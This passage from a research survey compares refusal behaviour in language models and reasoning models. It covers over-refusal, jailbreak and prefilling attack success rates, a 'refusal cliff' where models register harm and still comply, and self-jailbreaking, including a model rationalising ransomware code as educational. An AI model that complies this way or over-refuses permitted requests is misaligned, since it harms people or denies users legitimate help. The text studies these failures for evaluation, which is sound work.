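The questions may partly explain the asymmetry. Many of the knowledge questions name people or things that don't exist, so a probe could reach 95% by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it detect a privacy violation. Son and colleagues also measured transfer as accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so a probe can rank the new questions well and still score poorly if the best cut-off has moved.

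The evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. When Son and colleagues added either one to a model's activity, the model generally refused more harmless questions, though the increase was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. This shows that the directions can cause refusal, but not that a model which detects harm will also detect a missing fact. Two separate detectors could trigger the same refusal mechanism, and either could fail while the other worked.

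The study can't reveal such failures because Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the failure this filter would hide, in which reasoning models internally register a problem as unsolvable but answer it anyway.

### What happens when training targets one kind of refusal

Son and colleagues also trained the three original models on either safety refusal or knowledge refusal, then tested them on both. The table shows how the training affected their answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

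| Model and added training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, knowledge | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 39.5 | 20.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, safety | 45.5 | 12.6 | 41.9 |
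| Gemma 2 9B, knowledge | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 |

Safety training made all three models refuse more factual questions, but only Qwen became noticeably better at singling out the ones it would get wrong. Llama's refusals rose by 15 points while its wrong answers fell by less than 1, so nearly all of the new refusals replaced correct answers. Gemma's new refusals replaced right and wrong answers in about the same proportions as random refusal would.

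Knowledge training, in turn, made Llama's refusals on XSTest less accurate. Its refusal rate rose from 26.4% to 59.6% on harmless prompts and fell from 100% to 97% on unsafe ones, so its J dropped from 0.74 to 0.37.

The same experiment's AdvBench figures are hard to trust. They show Qwen2.5 7B refusing only 12.3% of the requests before any added training, but Wu and colleagues found almost no unsafe responses from the same model. Both can be true only if most of the responses were neither refusals nor unsafe.

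Instructions about one kind of refusal can also increase another kind. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three models harmless questions that the accompanying image couldn't answer. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusal by 19 to 45 points. An instruction to refuse only dangerous requests and answer harmless ones as usual should have had no effect. In two of the models it changed refusal by between −2 and +6 points, but in the smallest it raised refusal by 10 to 13 points. A tester who saw only the higher refusal rate could have mistaken it for better judgement about the images.

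## Does reasoning before answering make refusal more dependable on new prompts?

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make refusal more dependable. In five pairs of related models, the reasoning model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in one pair and clearly worse in two. Turning reasoning on within a single model mostly raises or lowers its refusal rate for harmful and harmless requests alike. The reasoning trace changes the outcome for some prompts, but for most, a simple classifier can predict whether the model will refuse before it has written any real reasoning.

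There was good reason to expect reasoning to make refusal more dependable, because a reasoning model can work out what the user wants from a disguised request before answering. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe how OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to recall a safety policy and apply it in its reasoning trace, a method called deliberative alignment. If reasoning works this way, it should help most with prompts that safety training didn't cover.

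### Scores on standard and disguised requests

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on eight sets of harmful requests. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Complied, % | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
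| AdvBench | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 30.1 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| JailbreakBench | 29.8 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| HEx-PHI | 32.0 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 8.6 |
| HarmBench | 57.2 | 49.4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 51.5 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 21.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7 | 68.0 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| FORTRESS | 91.2 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 44.9 |

Refusal rates carry over no better for reasoning models than for instruction-following models. Olmo complied with 3.4% of requests in AdvBench, 68.0% in WildJailbreak and 88.7% in FORTRESS. The models' ranking is more consistent, since Qwen3-8B is the least safe on all eight sets and GPT-OSS-20B is the safest on six. But Olmo scored about the same as Phi-4 and GPT-OSS on AdvBench, even though it complied with three times as many WildJailbreak requests as GPT-OSS.

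GPT-OSS-20B pays for its low rates. It refused 58.1% of the hard harmless requests from OR-Bench, while Qwen3-8B refused 6.4%.

### Five matched pairs

These rates don't show what reasoning contributes, because they aren't compared with those of similar models that answer without reasoning first. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, makes that comparison. It tested 18 models, including five pairs of a reasoning model and an instruction-following model from the same family. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench. The last column gives the reasoning model's refusal discrimination (J) minus its partner's, with a 95% interval.

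| Reasoning model / partner | Harmful refused, % | Harmless refused, % | Difference in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85 / 78 | 14 / 24 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen2.5 72B | 78 / 75 | 4 / 3 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91 / 97 | 39 / 32 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89 / 95 | 46 / 31 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 / 90 | 49 / 7 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

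The paper treats the QwQ and Gemini differences as too small to be conclusive. The interval for Gemini excludes zero, but a single run of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more.

Reasoning made little difference to refusal of harmful requests. Three of the reasoning models refused slightly more of them than their partners and two refused slightly fewer, and no gap exceeded 7 points. The models in each pair differed much more on harmless requests. A buyer who looked only at harmful requests would choose o4-mini, which refused 96% of them, over GPT-4.1 Mini, which refused 90%, but o4-mini also refused seven times as many harmless requests. It could still be the right choice for someone who cares far more about harmful answers. The two models score equally if an error on a harmful request counts nine times as much as one on a harmless request.

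The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. QwQ has less than half as many parameters as the model it is compared with, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini are separate products that OpenAI may have trained very differently. The Qwen3 pair is the closest match because both models share a base. When those two handled a request differently, the model that answers without reasoning first was right about three times as often as the reasoning model, for both harmful and harmless requests.

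DeepSeek R1's advantage is less certain than its interval suggests. In the main test, the models always chose the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, R1's over-refusal rose from 14% to 28% and its J fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The test didn't include V3 with random sampling, so R1's lead over V3 could be much smaller under that setting.

The paper credits R1's result to reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour in the trace as well as in the answer. As evidence, it compares R1 with a smaller model that learned to imitate R1's traces without that training. The smaller model refused 65% of the harmful requests, compared with 85% for R1 in the same comparison, and both refused 8% of the harmless ones. This suggests that writing R1-style traces isn't enough to produce R1's refusals. But R1 is about 20 times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of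 training from that of size.

### How the scorer and the prompts affect the comparison

The same paper also reports scores for its first run based on a search for fixed phrases, and this changes some of the results considerably. R1's advantage shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06, and QwQ goes from 0.03 ahead of its partner to 0.14 behind. For GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model outside the five pairs, the over-refusal rate is 78% with the phrase search and 3% with the judge model. Only the o4-mini and Qwen3 results are large and negative with both scoring methods.

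The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. In a small extra test, *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* replaced OR-Bench's prompts with 25 harmless requests that had set off OpenAI's moderation filter. The requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. o4-mini had refused about half of the OR-Bench prompts but refused none of these. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini reached a J of 1.00, and no reasoning model did worse than its partner.

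With 25 prompts, a model that refuses 11% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing none, so the test can't rule out moderate differences. But it suggests that much of o4-mini's deficit comes from prompts that OR-Bench's developers generated to look alarming.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and comparing these two modes removes most of the differences that exist between paired models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested ten such models among 32 open models on five standard benchmarks. Their headline finding was that the three safest models overall were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B.

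That ranking uses the worst case for each benchmark, meaning the highest success rate that any of several attacks had against a model. The most effective attacks insert text at the start of the model's own response, which only some services allow users to do. Against the strongest of these attacks, reasoning lowered the average success rate by 5.8 points. The benefit was much larger for GPT-OSS-120B, where the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 35.2% without reasoning and 0% with it.

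Without such attacks, reasoning tends to have the opposite effect. It made the switchable models less safe on four of the five benchmarks. But Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer is unsafe. They report the two separately for four models on SORRY-Bench.

| Unsafe on SORRY-Bench, % | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, trace or answer |
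|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79 | 11.48 | 15.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03 | 13.30 | 21.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47 | 9.25 | 15.43 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92 | 9.12 | 12.31 |
| Average | 9.30 | 10.79 | 16.31 |

Reasoning raises the average unsafe rate by 7.0 points when the reasoning trace is counted and by 1.5 points when only final answers are. The first measure suits a service that shows users the trace, and the second suits one that hides it. The direction of the effect also depends on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers, while GLM-4.5-Air gave about 40% fewer.

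These figures cover only harmful requests. Ri and colleagues tested both kinds, using 2,500 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and FORTRESS and 2,885 harmless ones, mostly from the hard part of OR-Bench and from FalseReject. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

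The changes mostly went in one direction for each model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. In the earlier bell-curve picture, reasoning seems to move the threshold for refusal more than it helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits what developers have disclosed about training. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to apply safety policies in its reasoning trace, whereas Qwen3-8B was trained to reason by imitating a larger model, without reinforcement learning of its own.

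Newer closed models have had less of this testing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. They studied how the models worded their refusals, such as whether they apologised or criticised the request. Switching reasoning on or off changed the frequency of these features by an average of only 2.0 percentage points. This is little evidence about safety, because a model can refuse more or less often without changing its style of refusal. Across all 16 models in the study, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on had the highest compliance rate, at 38%.

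Telling a reasoning model not to reason is a poor substitute for turning its reasoning off. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* gave seven reasoning models a system prompt asking for direct answers, and only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped writing reasoning traces. o4-mini's J fell from 0.45 to 0.22, which the paper takes as a sign that o4-mini depends on its reasoning. But GPT-5 Nano's J fell further, from 0.53 to 0.22, though it kept reasoning. The instruction itself evidently changes how models refuse, so o4-mini's drop can't be attributed to the missing trace.

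### How early does the outcome become predictable?

A reasoning trace can't do much to improve refusal if it rarely affects the outcome. Ri and colleagues tested whether it does by trying to predict refusal from the model's internal activity at the first token of the trace, when the model has processed the whole prompt but generated almost nothing. They trained a simple classifier on this activity and tested it on prompts that weren't in its training data.

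Across the four models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over refused and answered prompts, was between 76% and 88%. The first token's text was almost useless for prediction, so the information isn't simply in the opening word.

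This shows that refusal depends heavily on the prompt, which is unsurprising. Some requests are obviously harmful and others obviously aren't, and a model can get those right with or without reasoning. High accuracy across thousands of prompts is compatible with a trace that matters a great deal for the few hundred that are hard to call. To see this, split the variation in refusal into three parts:

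total variation = variation between prompts + variation between traces for the same prompt + variation between answers after the same trace

The classifier captures the first part, and Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the other two. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five answers after each trace. The StrongREJECT scorer rated every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores, which can't exceed 0.5.

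| What stays fixed | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| The prompt and the trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the trace removes nearly all the variation, so the trace must affect whether the model refuses some prompts. A model starts every trace for a given prompt from the same internal state. If one trace always ends in refusal and another always ends in compliance, the difference must come from the words the model happened to write in each trace.

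But there is little variation to remove. If all of it came from prompts that GPT-OSS-20B refuses exactly half the time, those prompts would make up only 9% of the set. The same calculation gives 42% for the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the prompt determines most outcomes and the reasoning trace determines many of the rest.

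### A decision in the first sentence

A reasoning trace can affect the outcome without leading the model to a better decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. For the distilled Llama model, the ten outcomes often agreed after the first sentence, while for GPT-OSS-20B, agreement grew more gradually over the trace.

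The wording of that first sentence could matter more than its content. For one request about identity theft, two openings that described someone else asking the question led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.07. Two that presented the request as the model's own problem led to 0.87 and 0.98, though another of this kind led to only 0.18. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from R1, which suggests that both models acquired this pattern from R1.

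This means rewording can change the result in a second way. A new phrasing may make a different opening more likely even if the model still recognizes the harm. That could make refusal in such a model less dependable than in one that answers at once, though none of these studies tested this directly.

Ri and colleagues argue that outcomes also settle early in models trained in other ways. They cut reasoning traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. Even at 20%, the answers almost always agreed. The average disagreement score was below 0.2, roughly what it would be if 19 in 20 answers came out the same way. Coin flips would score about 0.875.

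However, these final answers were sampled from the shortened trace. Their agreement shows that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there, but the rest of the trace could still change the answer. In most of the models it sometimes did, since they tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts after longer traces. Forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point had little effect.

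Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence in a sample of reasoning traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, mostly because at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text implied. So a trace can contain real deliberation, but most apparent deliberation has no measurable effect on the answer.

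### Traces that weigh the request

Testers would benefit if some kinds of reasoning trace were reliably better than others. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* sorted 2,844 traces into three types. In "deliberative" traces, the model treats the choice between refusing and complying as difficult and considers both sides. In "assessment" traces, it evaluates the request but treats the choice as obvious. "Minimal" traces contain little or no reasoning about safety. The table adds J, calculated from the published rates.

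| Type of trace | Share of traces, % | Harmful refused, % | Harmless answered, % | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61 | 81 | 81 | 0.62 |
| Assessment | 18 | 61 | 97 | 0.58 |
| Minimal | 21 | 59 | 89 | 0.48 |

The paper calls assessment traces a "diagnostic red flag" because models failed to refuse 39% of the harmful requests after writing them. But models wrongly refused only 3% of harmless requests after an assessment trace, compared with 19% after a deliberative one. The two types have nearly the same J, so they differ mainly in how readily models refuse. Whether assessment traces are worse depends on which error is more serious.

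The cause is also uncertain. The difference remains on 297 prompts for which different models wrote both types of trace, and the paper concludes that the style of reasoning explains it. Using the same prompts rules out differences between prompts as the cause, but not differences between models. Deliberative traces make up 85% of Qwen3 235B Thinking's output and 26% of o4-mini's, so the difference between trace types may partly reflect which models wrote them.

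More deliberation doesn't guarantee better refusal. Qwen3 235B Thinking deliberated more often than any other model but had the lowest J of the 17 in the main ranking. On prompts where both it and R1 deliberated, R1 refused 95% of the harmful requests and answered 73% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3 refused 86% and answered 57%.

The paper also reports that when Qwen3 was wrong and its partner was right, 79% of Qwen3's errors followed deliberative traces. But 85% of all Qwen3's traces were deliberative, so the 79% figure doesn't show that deliberation caused the errors.

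### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A model can also identify a prompt as harmful during its reasoning and still fail to refuse. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activity and applied it at every point in the reasoning trace. In several models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the trace, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Models with better safety scores, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

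The classifier was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary conversation, so it could succeed just by detecting a harmful topic. The high scores in the middle of the trace may therefore reflect the topic rather than an upcoming refusal. If so, these models detect harm throughout the trace but don't refuse, much like the models that detected harmful requests in low-resource languages and answered them anyway.

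Two experiments suggest that something suppresses refusal at the end of the reasoning trace. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, it refused more often, which matches Ri and colleagues' finding that more thinking tends to bring more compliance. Yin and colleagues also disabled about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current token. They chose the heads that lowered the refusal score most, and the attack success rate fell below 10%.

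Models sometimes justify complying in their reasoning traces. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, R1 refused a request for ransomware. Given the same request, Qwen3 235B Thinking discussed the harm in its trace and then supplied code that it presented as educational. Yong and Bach call a related pattern self-jailbreaking. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Yong and Bach found that further training on harmless tasks such as mathematics can lead models to rationalise complying with harmful requests, even undisguised ones.

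Self-jailbreaking is a particular problem for anyone relying on an old score, because a company that improves a well-tested model's mathematics may not expect its refusals to change. Li and colleagues found a large change of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B after training on R1's reasoning traces. On AdvBench requests with added text encouraging the model to comply, the attack success rate rose from 7.9% before the training to 58.6% after it.

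### Making models reason about safety

If models don't use their traces well, developers might prompt or train them to do better. Ri and colleagues tested nine published methods on the same four models. Three, PSR, SafeRemind and SafePath, insert safety reminders or checks while the model is reasoning. The other six train the model further, most of them on examples of safety reasoning. Over-refusal went up in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and model.

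Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly reduce one type of error by increasing the other. The results for J are more mixed. The table shows J for the three models with complete figures, calculated from the published rates. The values are all low because the harmful prompts are disguised and most of the harmless ones look dangerous.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
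|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| PSR | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| SafeRemind | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| SafePath | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| STAR-1 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SafeKey | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| R1-ACT | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| RAPO | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| STAIR | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Some of the improvement in Qwen3-8B would have come from extra caution alone, because before RAPO the model answered almost everything and so had a J near zero. RAPO, which rewards traces whose safety analysis matches the risk of the request, raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 6% to 35%. In the bell-curve picture, a model with Qwen3-8B's original separation and that much caution would refuse about 52% of the harmful prompts. After RAPO, Qwen3-8B refused 65%, so it also became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

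RAPO's result may not carry over to other prompts, because Ri and colleagues trained their version on 300 samples from WildJailbreak's training set, and WildJailbreak's test set supplies 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful prompts in this evaluation. RAPO's effect also depended on the model. It raised Olmo's J from 0.08 to 0.32, but it left Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe responses, was the only method that didn't lower J for any of the three models.

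Inserting reminders also didn't make the traces more deliberative by Ri and colleagues' measure. Models usually switched sides less often, and Phi-4's average fell from 0.66 switches per trace to 0.03 with PSR. But fewer switches can accompany better judgement, because a model that recognises a harmful request at once has no reason to switch sides. SafeRemind cut Olmo's switches by 79%, and Olmo's J still rose from 0.08 to 0.23.

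## Does safety training work on prompts unlike those it was trained on?

Safety training usually reduces unsafe responses to prompts that it didn't include, but part of the gain often comes from refusing more requests of every kind. In an extreme case, training on political requests alone almost eliminated unsafe responses on three general benchmarks, but the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Few studies measure how much their test prompts differ from their training prompts.

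### Bare refusals and written policies

The simplest safety training pairs thousands of harmful requests with short refusals. The refusals are nearly identical, so they show the model which requests to refuse but not why. A rule such as "refuse anything that mentions a weapon" might fit many of the examples just as well as "refuse anything that would help someone cause harm". This could explain why some models seem to react to surface patterns such as alarming words.

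Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, adds the missing reasons. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts and label each with a safety category, such as self-harm.
2. Give a reasoning model each prompt together with the written policy for its category, and have it produce a reasoning trace and an answer.
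3. Use another model to discard poor results.
4. Remove the policy text and train the model to produce the trace and the answer from the prompt alone.
5. Train the model further with reinforcement learning, often with a reward for safe answers.

After step 4, the model can no longer read the policy and has to recall it. In principle, this should help with unfamiliar prompts, since two requests with the same aim fall under the same rule however they are worded. But a model could also learn to recite the policy with little effect on its answer.

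OpenAI reported that the gains extended to languages and encodings left out of the safety training. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAR-1* that the method relied on proprietary data, so outsiders can't easily check how different the test prompts were from the training prompts.

### The same prompts with and without reasoning

STAR-1 is an open training set built in much the same way. Wang and colleagues wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about 40,961 harmful prompts. They kept only the results that GPT-4o gave full marks, then selected 1,000 of them, balancing topics and sources.

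They also trained models on the same examples without the reasoning traces, to find out what the reasoning contributes. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, calculated from the published safety rates. The first three models are reasoning models distilled from R1, and the last three are instruction-following models.

| Unsafe, % | StrongREJECT: before | Answers only | With reasoning | WildJailbreak: before | Answers only | With reasoning |
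|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.8 | 57.8 | 6.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.9 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 12.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 39.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 42.8 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 26.8 | 0.4 | 12.8 |

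The reasoning models improved more when trained on reasoning traces as well as answers, and more of the gain carried over to disguised prompts. With answers only, the 7B model improved by 52.7 points on StrongREJECT and 16.4 points on WildJailbreak, so about 31% of the gain carried over. With traces, it improved by 62.9 and 37.6 points, so about 60% carried over.

The instruction-following models showed the opposite pattern, with fewer unsafe responses to disguised prompts after training on answers alone. This counts against the idea that bare refusals can teach only surface patterns. It also suggests that the format of the training data matters. Training a reasoning model on answers without traces may disrupt how it normally works, and so may training an instruction-following model on long traces.

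We can't tell from these figures which version taught better judgement, because the comparison includes no harmless prompts. In a separate test, two reasoning models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts after STAR-1 training, counting each partial refusal as half an answer. Adding up to 915 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

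### What happens without harmless examples

*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the side effects can vary between models. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly harmful requests. They then trained five R1-distilled models on 15,000 of its refusals, 10,000 to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks. The training set contained no ordinary harmless requests.

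The gains on harmful prompts were large. The 32B model's average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on direct requests, from 0.73 to 0.27 under an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, and from 0.61 to 0.10 under one that uses persuasion. Zhang and colleagues took the training jailbreaks from a public collection but don't say which types it covers, so the model may have seen these types of attack in training.

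The results on XSTest look much less uniform. The table counts only full refusals and adds refusal discrimination (J), calculated from the published rates.

| Model size | Harmful refused, before → after, % | Harmless refused, before → after, % | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| 7B | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| 8B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 0.18 → 0.51 |
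| 14B | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 0.20 → 0.63 |
| 32B | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 0.22 → 0.62 |

The three largest models became much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the two smallest became worse. False refusals rose by 80 points for the 7B model, although Zhang and colleagues describe false refusals as increasing slightly. That model also had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, so it would have ranked first on a test without harmless ones.

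### Training a model on its own refusals

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own responses, without a written policy or a stronger model as a teacher. For each harmful prompt, they add an instruction that tells the model the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and refusal, and a safety classifier removes failures. The model answers harmless prompts normally. They train the model on these responses, leaving out the added instruction.

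The instruction matters because the model otherwise produces too few useful examples. A comparison run without it kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt with a 50% chance of a safe response passes this filter only about 3% of the time, so the training set consists mostly of prompts the model already answers safely. Training on that set didn't make Qwen3-8B any safer.

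The table compares ThinkSafe with three other methods on Qwen3-4B. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse after a short fixed trace, and SafeChain uses reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | HarmBench unsafe, % | StrongREJECT unsafe, % | WildJailbreak unsafe, % | XSTest harmless refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.21 | 8.31 | 43.00 | 0.80 |
| DirectRefusal | 33.06 | 3.19 | 36.20 | 32.00 |
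| SafeChain | 43.69 | 41.21 | 39.65 | 2.00 |
| STAR-1 | 33.72 | 5.75 | 35.15 | 6.80 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.63 | 0.32 | 7.45 | 2.80 |

ThinkSafe reduced unsafe responses far more than the other methods while adding only 2 points of over-refusal. Qwen3-8B also improved on Ri and colleagues' harder test, although they found that such methods mostly raise over-refusal. ThinkSafe succeeded without a policy, which suggests that written rules aren't essential, at least for a model that has already learned a good deal about harm in earlier training.

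DirectRefusal's results fit the surface-pattern explanation better. The training made the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, much more likely to refuse prompts that look alarming, but it did not make the model reliably safe. After training, the model refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts but still gave unsafe responses to 43.85% of the HarmBench requests.

Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the harmless examples. They averaged the three unsafe rates and the over-refusal rate into one score, where lower is better. Removing the reasoning worsened this score from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7B R1-distilled model but improved it from 29.6% to 27.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model. So reasoning in the training data usually helps reasoning models, but not always.

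The comparison may be unfair to STAR-1. Both teams started with an R1-distilled 7B model that gave unsafe responses to about 64% of StrongREJECT's requests. After STAR-1 training, the rate was 1.0% in Wang and colleagues' test and 47.92% in Lee and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The same data can therefore improve safety by different amounts depending on the training method, even with the same model and test prompts.

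### Unsafe behaviour that survives training

Safety training may add a new behaviour without removing the old one. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six instruction-following models on reasoning traces from seven teachers, using STAR-1's larger pool of prompts. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful test prompt. For many prompts that got an unsafe response on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe.

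Pathmanathan and Huang found that the unsafe responses were closer to what the model would have produced before training. They measured this by comparing the internal activity of the original and trained models on the same response. Choosing the response on which the two models' activity differed most cut attack success rates by about 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, whereas choosing at random made almost no difference. This method also lowered scores by about 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge, so it seems to favour any response that differs from the original model's, even a worse one.

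A model may revert to its original behavior most often on prompts that safety training covered poorly, which would explain some of the cases where the training doesn't carry over to new prompts. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure how much each test prompt differs from the training set.

### When training and test sets share ancestors

Finding test prompts that differ from the training prompts is harder than it seems, because public datasets contain prompts from one another. STAR-1's pool combines 18 sources, including HarmBench and HEx-PHI. WildJailbreak supplied about half of the raw prompts and is also one of STAR-1's four tests. JailbreakBench, another of the tests, includes some requests from HarmBench.

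Wang and colleagues removed training prompts that shared a long run of text with a test prompt or were too similar to one in vocabulary or meaning. Pathmanathan and Huang accordingly report no contamination between STAR-1's pool and their own tests, which also include WildJailbreak. But the remaining training prompts can still share a style with the test prompts. If one procedure produced both sets, a model can learn to recognise prompts made that way.

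The same problem may affect ThinkSafe, which uses SafeChain's prompts. These have the same four labels as WildJailbreak's prompts (plain or adversarial, harmful or harmless), so they probably come from WildJailbreak. ThinkSafe's result on HarmBench is therefore better evidence of transfer than its result on WildJailbreak. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether RealSafe-R1's training and test prompts overlap.

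"Out of distribution" can mean several things. The loosest meaning is that no test prompt copies a training prompt, which STAR-1's filtering largely ensures. A stricter meaning requires test prompts written by different people or by a different method. The strictest requires topics, languages or disguises that never appeared in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training met only the loosest standard, since both halves of their data used the same form of rewording.

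### Measuring how different the prompts are

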